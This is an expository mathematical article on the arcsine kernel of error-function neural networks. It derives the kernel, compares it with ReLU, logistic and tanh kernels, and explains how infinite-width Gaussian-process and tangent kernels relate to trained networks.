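# The arcsine kernel of sigmoidal networks, and how well infinite-width kernels describe trained networks

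## Sigmoidal networks, random weights and kernel prediction

The arcsine kernel is a formula for the similarity between two inputs of a neural network. It is the product of a single neuron's outputs at the two inputs, averaged over random Gaussian weights. When the neuron's activation function is the error function, this average has a closed form that contains an arcsine. Christopher Williams published the formula in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996) and used it to make predictions with a network of infinitely many neurons, which takes some matrix algebra and no training. Kernels of this kind have since become a standard theory of very wide networks. It is harder to say how much they explain about the networks that people actually train, and the answer depends on what it means for a kernel to describe a network.

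### The network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training means setting those numbers so that the function fits a collection of examples. A network with one hidden layer takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns a single number:

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j φ(u_j·x), with j running from 1 to H.

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. Neuron j has input weights u_j, and the weighted sum u_j·x is its pre-activation. The activation function φ turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output. The network multiplies that output by an output weight v_j, adds up the products from all H neurons, and adds a constant b, the output bias. H is the width of the network.

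Each neuron also has its own bias, a constant added to its pre-activation. Williams includes the bias by putting a 1 in front of every input, so that x stands for (1, x_1, …, x_d) and the first entry of u_j acts as the bias. The formulas below use the same convention. A network with 10 inputs and 100 neurons has 100 × 11 input weights, 100 output weights and one output bias, or 1,201 parameters in all.

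If φ were a straight line, the sum would be a linear function of x, however many neurons it had. But Williams cites a result by Kurt Hornik that networks with one hidden layer can approximate essentially any function as the number of neurons grows, for a wide class of nonlinear activation functions that excludes polynomials. A small network can be enough for a simple curve. *Understanding Two-Layer Neural Networks with Smooth Activation Functions* (2025), which counts the output layer as the second layer, uses ten neurons to fit the curve x³ + 3 between 0 and 1, sampled at steps of 0.01.

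### Three sigmoidal functions

A sigmoidal activation is a bounded, S-shaped function that is flat far to the left, rises in the middle, and is flat again far to the right. Three such functions recur in the literature.

The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), rises from −1 to 1. The error function, erf(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ e^(−t²) dt, also rises from −1 to 1. For positive z, erf(z/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −z and z.

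Logistic and tanh are the same curve up to shifting and stretching:

logistic(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2.

Multiplying the top and bottom of tanh(z/2) by e^(−z/2) gives (1 − e^(−z))/(1 + e^(−z)), and adding 1 and halving then gives the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). So we can rewrite any logistic network as a tanh network by halving all the input and output weights and adding half the sum of the old output weights to b. This is exact for any given set of weights. Random weights need more care, because halving a weight quarters its variance and the new output bias depends on the v_j.

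The link between tanh and erf is only approximate:

tanh(z) ≈ erf(√π z/2).

*Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (Mobahi, 2016) uses this form. The factor √π/2 gives both curves a slope of 1 at the origin. Away from the origin, the rescaled erf is slightly larger in magnitude than tanh, by at most about 0.035, near |z| = 1.4. It also flattens sooner. At z = 3, it is about 0.0002 below its limit of 1, while tanh is 0.005 below.

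Erf and tanh can both be obtained by adding random noise to z, applying a hard step that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and averaging the result. Gaussian noise gives an erf curve and logistic noise gives a tanh curve. The curves are similar because the logistic distribution has a bell shape like the Gaussian's, though with heavier tails. *Fermi-Dirac machines as quantizations of neurons* (2026) calls erf a Gaussian approximation of tanh on this basis.

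Practitioners have mostly preferred tanh and logistic to erf, but theorists like erf because its Gaussian averages have exact formulas. Mobahi points out that tanh averaged over Gaussian shifts of its argument has no closed form, whereas erf(az), averaged over shifts with standard deviation σ, is another error function, erf(az/√(1 + 2a²σ²)). *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) uses erf(z/√2) for the same reason, and all the Gaussian averages in its equations have exact formulas. Dividing every input weight by √2 converts a network built on erf(z) into one that computes erf(z/√2), so the choice between them is a matter of convention. It changes the constants in published formulas, however, so readers comparing two papers should check which version each uses.

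### Random weights and gradient descent

A network's parameters are usually initialized at random, often from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so an untrained network is a random function. The shape of this function depends strongly on the variance of the input weights. Small weights keep the pre-activations near zero, where a sigmoidal function is almost linear, while large weights push most pre-activations onto the flat parts of the sigmoid, so each neuron behaves nearly like a hard step.

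Training then uses n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, the output that the network ought to give. A loss function measures the misfit. The squared loss is

L = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

Gradient descent computes the slope of L with respect to every parameter, moves each parameter a small step downhill, and repeats. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lecture notes* that a low loss on the training examples is only an intermediate goal, and that the purpose is to predict labels for inputs not used in training. A network can fit its training examples well and still fail at this.

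Write r_i = f(x_i) − y_i for the error on example i. The derivative of L with respect to the output weight v_j is Σ_i r_i φ(u_j·x_i), where the only factor specific to neuron j is its output on each training input. If the input weights are fixed, those outputs are constants and f is linear in the v_j and b, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is global. The derivative with respect to the input weights u_j is Σ_i r_i v_j φ′(u_j·x_i) x_i, which includes both the output weight and the derivative of the activation function, and both change during training. Most of the difficulty in the theory of trained networks comes from this second expression.

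### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) of two inputs that one can read as their similarity. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give the exact conditions. The function must be symmetric, and for any inputs x_1, …, x_n and any real coefficients c_1, …, c_n it must satisfy

Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0.

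Equivalently, the n × n kernel matrix K, with entries k(x_i, x_j), has no negative eigenvalues. A common example is the squared-exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter γ sets the distance over which it falls.

Any list of features that describes an input also defines a kernel. Let g(x) be the list of features for input x, and let k(x, x′) be the inner product g(x)·g(x′). The double sum above is then the squared length of the vector Σ_i c_i g(x_i), so it cannot be negative. The outputs of a network's hidden neurons are a list of features, so every hidden layer defines a kernel.

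Kernels also appear in probability theory. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean function and covariance function specify it completely. The mean function is zero in everything that follows, and the covariance function k(x, x′) measures how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. Every covariance function is a kernel, and Kanagawa and colleagues note that every kernel is also the covariance function of some Gaussian process.

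Kernel regression uses similarities to predict. Let X stand for the training inputs and y for the column of their labels. When the labels contain no noise, the prediction at a new input x is

f̂(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y.

The row k(x, X) lists the new input's similarity to each training input, and the column y holds the labels. Without K⁻¹ between them, the formula would weight each label by similarity alone, and a cluster of near-identical training inputs would count many times over. The inverse corrects for that overlap. Suppose two training inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.5 to the new input. If they have similarity 0 to each other, each label gets a weight of 0.5. If they have similarity 0.9 to each other, they carry nearly the same information, and each weight drops to about 0.26. The inverse also makes the formula reproduce the training labels. When x is a training input,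 k(x, X) is a row of K, and multiplying it by K⁻¹ gives that input's label a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The formula requires K to have an inverse, which it doesn't if, for instance, the same training input occurs twice.

The terms of the formula can be grouped in two ways. The product k(x, X)K⁻¹ is a list of n weights, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. Alternatively, K⁻¹y is a list of n coefficients α_i, so the prediction is Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), a weighted sum of similarity functions, each centred on one training input. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that f̂ has two further descriptions. If the unknown function is drawn from the Gaussian process with covariance k, then f̂(x) is its expected value at x given the labels. f̂ is also the smoothest of the functions that can be built from the kernel and pass through the data, with smoothness defined by the kernel.

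The Gaussian process also gives an error bar for the prediction at x, based on the variance that remains after seeing the data, k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x). This variance doesn't involve the labels, so the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie, which is misleading unless the kernel suits the problem. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, independent label noise of variance σ² adds σ² to each diagonal entry of K, and the prediction then no longer has to pass through every label. The main practical limitation is that inverting K takes time proportional to n³.

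For the comparison with neural networks, it matters that the kernel determines the weights k(x, X)K⁻¹ without using the labels y. Giving the same images different labels would not change the similarities between them.

### Three claims about a network and a kernel

The claim that a kernel describes a network can refer to an untrained network, a network in which gradient descent adjusts only the output layer, or one in which it adjusts every layer. The literature is easy to misread because the same regression formula appears in all three cases, but each case needs its own argument and evidence.

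Before training, a network with randomly drawn weights is a random function. As the width grows, its values at any fixed inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, so the network approaches a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. This follows from a limit theorem for sums of many independent terms, and the natural way to test it is to draw many networks and look at the distribution of their outputs. Neither the proof nor the test uses labels. Williams built on a theorem of this type by Radford Neal, which shows that the limit exists but does not give the kernel.

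One can use the labels by treating the random network as a Bayesian prior, which describes which functions are plausible before seeing data, and then conditioning on the training examples. This gives the kernel regression formula, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* as exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network. The procedure is like drawing an enormous number of random networks, keeping those that happen to fit the data, and averaging their predictions. Gradient descent instead starts from one random network and changes it until it fits.

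When the input weights stay fixed at their random values and gradient descent trains only the output layer's parameters, v and b, the network is a linear model on fixed random features. Much of the argument is then ordinary linear regression and holds at any width. If the output weights start at zero, the learning rate is small enough and K is invertible, gradient descent converges to k(x, X)K⁻¹y, where k is the kernel defined by this particular hidden layer. The network must be wide enough for K to be invertible, because H neurons and a bias supply only H + 1 features, and K has no inverse when there are more training examples than features.

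The width also matters because a finite hidden layer has its own kernel, which depends on the random draw. A further argument is needed to show that this empirical kernel converges to the infinite-width one, and according to Lee and colleagues, it does. They also show that in the limit, fully training only the output layer with gradient descent, starting from random weights, gives predictions with the same distribution as the Bayesian ones. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, states the same equivalence.

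**When every layer is trained**, as is normal, the previous argument fails at its first step because the features change. Each update changes the u_j, and therefore the hidden outputs and the kernel they define. A different kernel, the tangent kernel, can still describe training. It compares two inputs by how the network's output at each responds to small changes in all the parameters. In a network of finite width, this kernel also changes during training. Kernel regression describes the training accurately only if that change is negligible, which requires a separate proof with conditions on the width, the learning rate and the scaling of the weights.

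Even where the conditions hold, the result differs from the Bayesian one. Lee and colleagues find that the predictions of infinitely wide networks trained in this way are again Gaussian but do not correspond to Bayesian inference in any probabilistic model. A possible exception is when the two kernels are proportional, as they are for a network with a linear activation and no biases. *Neural Networks Asymptotic Behaviours for the Resolution of Inverse Problems* (2024) also reports that this training and Bayesian inference disagree once all the parameters are trained.

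Infinite-width theorems cannot establish whether a network with a few hundred or a few thousand neurons per layer is close enough to the limit. Lee and colleagues report excellent agreement between finite networks and their linear approximations across several architectures. Helias and colleagues classify both kernels as "lazy learning", in which the weights after training are distributed much as they were at the start, and regard feature learning as central to why real networks outperform the kernel that the random network defines. Both views can be right for different networks and tasks, so deciding which applies in a given case requires comparing a trained network directly with its kernel's prediction on the same data.

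## The average of two sigmoidal neurons in closed form

Take one hidden neuron with randomly drawn input weights u and multiply its outputs at two inputs, x and x′. The average of this product over all draws of u is

V(x, x′) = E[φ(u·x) φ(u·x′)],

where φ is the activation function and E stands for the average. The weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. When the weights are independent, Σ is diagonal and lists their variances. V(x, x) is the neuron's mean squared output at x.

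V is a kernel for any φ because it is an inner product of features. When φ is the error function, V is the arcsine kernel. By a central limit argument, it is also the covariance of an infinitely wide network, up to a scale factor and a bias term.

### Three numbers in place of all the weights

As written, V is an integral over all d + 1 input weights of the neuron. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, that means 785 dimensions. But the weights matter only through the two pre-activations u·x and u·x′, and each of these is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, use this to reduce the integral to two dimensions. The two pre-activations have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, which three numbers determine completely:

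- a = xᵀΣx, the variance of u·x
- b = x′ᵀΣx′, the variance of u·x′
- c = xᵀΣx′, the covariance of the two

(The output bias, also called b earlier, doesn't affect this average.) Suppose the neuron's bias has variance σ₀² and every other input weight has variance σ₁². If x and x′ now denote the inputs without their leading 1, then a is σ₀² + σ₁²‖x‖² and c is σ₀² + σ₁² x·x′.

The reduction holds for every activation function. With equal weight variances, V depends on two images only through their lengths and their inner product. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves all three unchanged, so the kernel cannot use information about which pixels are neighbours.

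For the error function, the two-dimensional integral has the closed form

V(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin( 2c / √((1 + 2a)(1 + 2b)) ).

Williams credits David Saad and David Barber with help in obtaining this formula. He later published a journal version of his paper, *Computation with infinite neural networks* (Williams, 1998). The formula is also called the "neural network kernel" and the "arcsin kernel" (*Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules*, 2025).

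### Derivation by differentiating under the integral

Williams describes his derivation in a three-sentence footnote. The steps below fill in the details, with s = u·x and t = u·x′ for the two pre-activations.

First, put an extra parameter λ into one of the factors:

V(λ) = E[erf(λs) erf(t)].

At λ = 0 this is zero, because erf(0) = 0. At λ = 1 it is the average we want. The derivative of erf(z) is (2/√π) e^(−z²), so

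V′(λ) = (2/√π) E[s e^(−λ²s²) erf(t)].

This removes one of the two error functions. To deal with the other, hold s fixed and average over t. Given s, the variable t is Gaussian with mean (c/a)s and variance b − c²/a. The rule for averaging an error function over Gaussian shifts then gives erf(ks) as the average of erf(t), where

k = (c/a) / √(1 + 2b − 2c²/a).

Only an integral over s remains. Its integrand is a constant times s e^(−ms²) erf(ks), with m = λ² + 1/(2a). The factor s e^(−ms²) is the derivative of −e^(−ms²)/(2m), so integration by parts replaces erf(ks) by its derivative and leaves an ordinary Gaussian integral. After substituting for k and m, the result is

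V′(λ) = (2/π) · 2c / [ (1 + 2aλ²) √((1 + 2aλ²)(1 + 2b) − 4c²λ²) ].

Let r(λ) = 2cλ / √((1 + 2aλ²)(1 + 2b)). Differentiating r shows that V′(λ) equals (2/π) r′(λ)/√(1 − r(λ)²), which is the derivative of (2/π) arcsin r(λ). Since V and r are both zero at λ = 0, V(λ) = (2/π) arcsin r(λ) for every λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula.

The same technique works for some other activation functions. Tsuchida and colleagues used it to find the kernel of the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a newer activation function that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. They put a parameter into each of the two factors.

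### Derivation from noisy thresholds

A second derivation avoids the integrals and explains the 1s and 2s in the formula. It rests on the fact that an erf curve is the hard step sign(z) averaged over Gaussian noise. For noise ε of standard deviation σ, Mobahi gives the average of sign(z + ε) as erf(z/(√2σ)). If the noise has variance 1/2, then √2σ = 1 and

erf(z) = E[sign(z + ε)].

Use independent noise terms ε and ε′ for the two factors of V. Then

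V(x, x′) = E[sign(s + ε) sign(t + ε′)],

where the average now runs over both the weights and the noise. The noise raises the two variances to a + 1/2 and b + 1/2. It leaves the covariance at c, because the noise terms are independent of each other and of the weights. The correlation between s + ε and t + ε′ is then

ρ = c / √((a + 1/2)(b + 1/2)) = 2c / √((1 + 2a)(1 + 2b)),

which is the quantity inside the arcsine.

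We still need to find how often two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have the same sign. Rescaling each variable to variance 1 doesn't change its sign. The rescaled pair has the same distribution as the inner products g·p and g·q, where g is a vector of two independent standard Gaussian numbers, and p and q are fixed unit vectors in the plane at an angle ω = arccos ρ. The inner products have opposite signs exactly when the line perpendicular to g separates p from q. Every direction of g is equally likely, so this happens with probability ω/π. The product of the signs is −1 in that case and 1 otherwise, so its average is 1 − 2ω/π. Because arccos ρ = π/2 − arcsin ρ, this average equals (2/π) arcsin ρ.

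The probability that both variables are positive is half the probability that their signs agree, or 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). This result, called the orthant formula, reappears below for logistic neurons.

Helias and colleagues mention the averaged step for a single error function, but they use a tabulated integral for the product of two. Their method also covers pre-activations with non-zero means, though its answer contains a special function.

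### A worked example

Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 45°, x = (1, 0) and x′ = (1, 1)/√2. Leave out the bias and give both weights variance 1. Then a = b = 1 and c = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, so

V(x, x) = (2/π) arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465,

V(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin(√2/3) ≈ 0.313.

*Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (2020) obtains the same value of (2/π) arcsin(2/3) by summing a series.

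Changing the weight variance changes more than the overall size of the kernel:

| Weight variance | V(x, x) | V(x, x′) | Ratio V(x, x′)/V(x, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.0088 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.313 | 0.673 |
| 100 | 0.936 | 0.497 | 0.531 |
| Limit of large variance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

**With small weights**, the kernel is nearly linear, because erf(z) is close to (2/√π)z near zero, which makes V close to (4/π)c. In the first row, the ratio equals the cosine of 45° to three decimals. Kernel regression with such a kernel produces nearly linear functions.

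When the weights are large, the noise variance of 1/2 is negligible next to a and b, and the neurons act as hard thresholds. Williams gives the limit as V ≈ 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. It holds when ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖² are much larger than (1 + 2σ₀²)/(2σ₁²). The limit is 0.5 at 45° and −1 for opposite inputs, because almost every neuron then outputs 1 for one input and −1 for the other.

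V(x, x) approaches its limit more slowly than V(x, x′) does. At weight variance a = 100, V(x, x′) is within 0.004 of its limit, while V(x, x) is still 0.064 short. The gap for identical inputs shrinks as about 0.64/√a, so it falls below 0.01 only when the variance reaches about 4,000. In the noisy-threshold description, this gap remains because the independent noise terms can still give s + ε and s + ε′ different signs when s is close to zero.

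The number of inputs, d, also affects a. If 784 inputs each have size about 1 and every weight has variance 1, then a is about 784 and the kernel is already close to the threshold limit. This is one reason to divide the weight variance by d, as *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) does. Then a equals σ_b² + σ_W²‖x‖²/d and doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

### Position, distance and sign

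Many standard kernels, such as the squared-exponential kernel, are stationary, which means they depend only on the difference x − x′. Williams points out that the arcsine kernel is not stationary, because the weights are centred on zero, which singles out the origin.

For example, if the input is one-dimensional and the bias and weight both have variance 1, then c = 1 + xx′. V is 0.345 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 0.939 for the inputs 10 and 11, which are equally far apart. A neuron with bias u₀ and weight u₁ changes sign at −u₀/u₁. This point lies between 0 and 1 for a quarter of all neurons, but between 10 and 11 for only about 0.3%. Random networks of this kind therefore vary mostly near the origin and flatten out away from it.

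This affects predictions far from the data. As an input moves outwards along a fixed direction, its arcsine similarity to each training input approaches a constant, and so does the prediction of kernel regression. With a squared-exponential kernel, the similarities and the prediction both fall to zero.

Networks of Gaussian neurons can also have a nonstationary kernel. In the same paper, Williams derives the kernel for neurons whose output is a Gaussian bump, exp(−‖x − u‖²/(2σ_g²)), with centres u drawn from a Gaussian of variance σ_u² around the origin. This kernel is a squared exponential multiplied by two factors that decay as x and x′ move away from the origin. As σ_u goes to infinity, and the output weights grow to compensate, the decay disappears and the kernel becomes a multiple of exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(4σ_g²)), which is stationary. The arcsine kernel has no such stationary limit as its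 weight variances grow.

Without a bias, the arcsine kernel is also odd, because replacing x by −x reverses the sign of c and therefore of V. Every prediction built from the kernel then satisfies f̂(−x) = −f̂(x), so it cannot equal 1 at both x and −x, however much data is used. If both are training inputs, their rows in the kernel matrix are negatives of each other and the matrix has no inverse. A random bias in the hidden neurons removes this restriction. In the one-dimensional example, the inputs 1 and −1 then have c = 1 − 1 = 0, so they are uncorrelated and can take any two labels.

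### Conventions and misprints

Published versions of the formula differ, sometimes for good reason. Using erf(z/√2) in the network halves a, b and c inside the arcsine, so the kernel is (2/π) arcsin(c/√((1 + a)(1 + b))), with no 2s under the root. Helias and colleagues also print a version without them, because their symbol for the covariance already includes a factor of 2. *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks* (Tirer, Bruna and Giryes, 2020) gives the formula in the same form as Williams, in terms of the two variances and the covariance.

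Other versions contain errors. The case a = b = c = 1, for which the correct value is 0.465, exposes two of them.

- The appendix of Han, Zandieh and colleagues (2022), *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations*, has 1 + a² where it should have 1 + 2a², with a denoting a standard deviation. In the test case this gives exactly 1. That is impossible, since an erf neuron's output is always smaller than 1 in magnitude. For identical inputs with larger variances, the formula asks for the arcsine of a number above 1.
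- *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) derives the case x = x′ with two extra parameters. The last line of its derivation has the wrong denominator and gives 0.262 in the test case, although the recurrence printed directly below it is correct.

The third error appears only when the two inputs differ. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) writes the kernel with an arctangent, which is valid. For x = x′, (2/π) arctan(a/√(a + 1/4)) equals (2/π) arcsin(2a/(1 + 2a)). But the paper's recurrence for two inputs uses the square roots of the variance and covariance instead of the variance and covariance themselves. For the 45° example with unit weight variance, it gives 0.379 instead of 0.313.

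### The kernel of ReLU neurons

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z) and has largely replaced sigmoidal functions in practice. Its average also has a closed form, which Tirer and colleagues credit to Cho and Saul (2009). With θ now standing for the angle whose cosine is c/√(ab),

V_ReLU = (√(ab)/(2π)) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

This is called an arc-cosine kernel because θ is an arccosine. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) gives it and the arcsine kernel in matching notation.

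The ReLU and arcsine kernels differ mainly in how the weight variance affects them. Without a bias, multiplying the weight variance by 100 multiplies the whole ReLU kernel by 100 and doesn't change its shape. In the 45° example, V(x, x) is 0.5 and V(x, x′) is 0.378 at unit variance, and their ratio is 0.755 at any variance. A common factor cancels from the noise-free kernel regression formula, so the weight variance doesn't affect those predictions. With erf neurons, the weight variance does affect the predictions because it sets how sharply each neuron switches, so a user of the arcsine kernel has to choose it or fit it to the data.

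The ReLU kernel is never negative, and it is zero for opposite inputs because at most one of the two outputs can be nonzero. It also grows in proportion to the length of each input, so predictions far from the data usually continue along straight lines instead of leveling off.

The arcsine and arc-cosine kernels are related in the threshold limit. Han and colleagues describe arc-cosine kernels for functions that are zero for negative z and z^q for positive z. ReLU is the case q = 1. The case q = 0 is a step from 0 to 1, whose kernel is 1/2 − θ/(2π). Since sign(z) is twice this step minus 1, its kernel is four times the step's kernel minus 1, or 1 − 2θ/π, which is the large-weight limit of the arcsine kernel.

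### Logistic and tanh neurons

Logistic neurons differ from erf neurons first of all in their mean. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 over random weights. Substituting logistic(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2 into the definition of V and multiplying out gives

V_logistic = 1/4 + (1/4) E[tanh(s/2) tanh(t/2)].

The two terms with a single tanh vanish because tanh is odd and the pre-activations are symmetric around zero. The constant 1/4, which is the same for every pair of inputs, can be most of the kernel. In the 45° example with unit variance, V(x, x) is about 0.293 and V(x, x′) is about 0.280. Their ratio is 0.96, compared with 0.67 for erf. The constant acts like extra variance in the output bias. It shifts the whole random function up or down and does not depend on how similar the inputs are.

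The remaining average has no known closed form. Han and colleagues list fourteen types of activation function with their kernels, and neither the logistic function nor tanh is among them. One solution is to replace the logistic function by a similar curve that does have exact averages. *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning* (2021) uses the probit approximation,

logistic(z) ≈ Φ(√(π/8) z),

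where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The factor √(π/8) makes the slopes agree at zero. The largest error is about 0.018, near |z| = 2.8. This is the approximation of tanh by erf in another form, with half the error because the logistic curve is half as tall. (The same paper misstates the link between the two functions as tanh(a) = 2s(a) + 1, where s is the logistic function.)

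With this replacement, the average of the product is the orthant probability, and

V_logistic ≈ 1/4 + (1/(2π)) arcsin( πc / √((8 + πa)(8 + πb)) ).

For the 45° example, the approximation gives 0.295 and 0.282, while the exact values are 0.293 and 0.280. The error is larger relative to the part that varies between inputs, about 5%. Because this percentage is nearly the same for both values, the approximation mostly changes the scale of this part and barely changes its shape.

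For tanh neurons, the corresponding formula is

V_tanh ≈ (2/π) arcsin( πc / √((2 + πa)(2 + πb)) ).

Approximating tanh with a rescaled erf gives V(x, x) = 0.418 at unit variance, compared with the exact value of 0.394. The approximation is too high because the rescaled erf is slightly larger in magnitude than tanh. Tanh has mean zero over random weights, so its kernel has no constant term. Without a bias, the kernel is also odd, like the arcsine kernel.

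Numerical integration, or quadrature, avoids the approximation. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, write the average in terms of two independent standard normal variables g and h:

V = E[ φ(√a g) φ(√b (κg + √(1 − κ²) h)) ], with κ = c/√(ab).

One can evaluate this on a grid of values for g and h. When x = x′, κ is 1 and h drops out, so a single sum is enough. Smooth activation functions need few points. For the logistic function at unit variance, squaring the output at the eleven integers from −5 to 5, weighting each square by the standard normal density and summing gives 0.2934, correct to four decimals.

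Random sampling is much less efficient, because its variance falls only in proportion to the number of samples, so one more correct decimal takes a hundred times as many samples. Martens and colleagues needed very precise one-dimensional averages to solve for the settings of their activation functions, and used a quadrature rule with 100,000 points between −10 and 10. Computing the points and weights took about 15 minutes, but they could be stored and reused for every later average.

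A kernel matrix for n training inputs has about n²/2 distinct entries, so computing a separate two-dimensional integral for each one soon takes a lot of computation. Han and colleagues describe an earlier method that computes the average once on a grid of variances and covariances and interpolates between the grid points. Their own method replaces the activation function with a polynomial, for which the average is a finite sum. With erf neurons, each entry takes one square root and one arcsine.

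## From many random neurons to a Gaussian process

The arcsine kernel describes a single random neuron, but a network sums H of them. Neal showed why this sum approaches a Gaussian process as H grows, and how its covariance follows from the single-neuron average V(x, x′).

### Neal's argument

Williams restates the argument for the network f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j φ(u_j·x). It needs four premises:

- The input weights u_1, …, u_H are independent draws from one distribution.
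- The output weights v_j are independent of each other and of the input weights, with mean zero and variance ω²/H.
- The output bias b is independent of everything else, with mean zero and variance σ_b².
- Each neuron's output has finite variance, which any bounded activation function guarantees.

The covariance comes from multiplying out f(x)f(x′) and averaging. Any product of two different output weights averages to zero, and so does any product of b with an output weight. This leaves b² and H identical terms, each equal to (ω²/H)V(x, x′), so

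K(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² V(x, x′).

K is the neural network Gaussian process kernel, or NNGP kernel. For erf neurons, V is the arcsine kernel.

For any n inputs x_1, …, x_n, neuron j contributes the list of numbers v_jφ(u_j·x_1), …, v_jφ(u_j·x_n), and the network adds H such lists. The lists are independent and identically distributed with finite variance, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a joint Gaussian as H grows. The limit is a Gaussian process because this holds for every choice of inputs. The output weights need not be Gaussian, but the output bias must be, because it is a single term and the central limit theorem does not apply to it.

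Giving the output weights v_j variance ω²/H is equivalent to drawing them with fixed variance ω² and dividing by √H, which is the standard scaling. If the variance of the v_j stayed fixed as H grew, the variance of the output would grow in proportion to H. If the variance of the v_j fell as 1/H², the sum would shrink to zero and leave only the bias.

A network with several outputs has one shared hidden layer and a separate set of output weights for each output. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) states the limit theorem for this case. In the limit, the outputs are independent of each other, so labels for one output don't affect an infinitely wide Bayesian network's predictions for another.

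### When a premise fails

A user who doesn't know what variance to give the output weights may draw the variance at random too. Williams points out that the weights are then no longer independent, because they share the same random variance, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply. If the first thousand weights are large, the shared variance is probably large, and the next weight is probably large too.

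Suppose ω² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and there is no output bias. For each value of ω² the infinite network is a Gaussian process, but the mixture of the two isn't. The average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f² is 3.75 for the mixture, compared with 3 for a Gaussian with mean zero, and adding neurons doesn't bring it down to 3. The error bars on the mixture's predictions also depend on the labels, unlike those of a single Gaussian process, because large labels are evidence for the larger variance.

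Williams addresses this problem by holding the variances fixed while taking the limit and averaging over them afterwards. For each setting of the variances, the Gaussian process gives a formula for the probability of the observed labels, so a sampling method has to explore only a few variances instead of thousands of weights.

Infinite variance causes a different failure. If the output weights follow a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give it infinite variance, then for any given hidden layer the weighted sum is also Cauchy at every width. A few neurons with very large weights dominate the output, no matter how many others there are.

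Williams also notes that the central limit theorem no longer holds in the limit that makes his Gaussian-bump kernel stationary, where the centres spread out and ω² grows without bound. The bumps then lie far apart, so only a few of the H neurons respond to any given input, and a sum of a few terms need not be close to Gaussian. Letting H go to infinity before spreading the centres avoids the problem.

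### Exact covariance, approximately Gaussian outputs

With one hidden layer, K is the exact covariance of the outputs at every width H, even for a single neuron, because the calculation doesn't assume that H is large. A large H is needed only to make the distribution of the outputs approximately Gaussian.

A network with one neuron, no biases and very large input weights can have a Gaussian output at every input without being a Gaussian process. The neuron outputs 1 or −1, so f(x) is v or −v, where v is the output weight. If v is Gaussian, f(x) is exactly Gaussian at any single input. For two inputs at 45°, the neuron gives the same sign three times out of four, so the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is 0.5, as the arcsine kernel predicts. But f(x′) always equals f(x) or −f(x), whereas two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation 0.5 can take any pair of values.

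*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* checks both facts by simulation, with ten million random networks at each of ten widths from 2 to 1,000. For products of two outputs, the deviation from the kernel stayed below the sampling noise at every width. For products of four and six outputs, the deviation from the Gaussian prediction fell roughly as 1/H until it was too small to distinguish from the noise. The erf test is narrow because its six inputs all lay between 0.002 and 0.012, where a random network with biases of variance 1 is nearly constant.

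The size of the error is easiest to see by fixing the hidden layer. If the output weights and bias are Gaussian, then for a given hidden layer the outputs are exactly Gaussian, with covariance

K̂(x, x′) = σ_b² + (ω²/H) Σ_j φ(u_j·x) φ(u_j·x′).

This is the network's empirical kernel, K̂. The distribution of a finite random network is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible K̂, and Helias and colleagues write it in this form. K̂ is an average of H independent terms, so it fluctuates around its mean K by order 1/√H.

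The numbers are simple when the pre-activation has variance 1/2, because the output of an erf neuron is then uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The square of the output has mean 1/3 and standard deviation 0.298, so without an output bias, K̂(x, x) has a relative fluctuation of 0.894/√H. The excess kurtosis of f(x), which is the ratio used above minus 3, is three times the square of this relative fluctuation, or 2.4/H.

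| Width H | Relative fluctuation of K̂(x, x) | Excess kurtosis of f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 8.9% | 0.024 |
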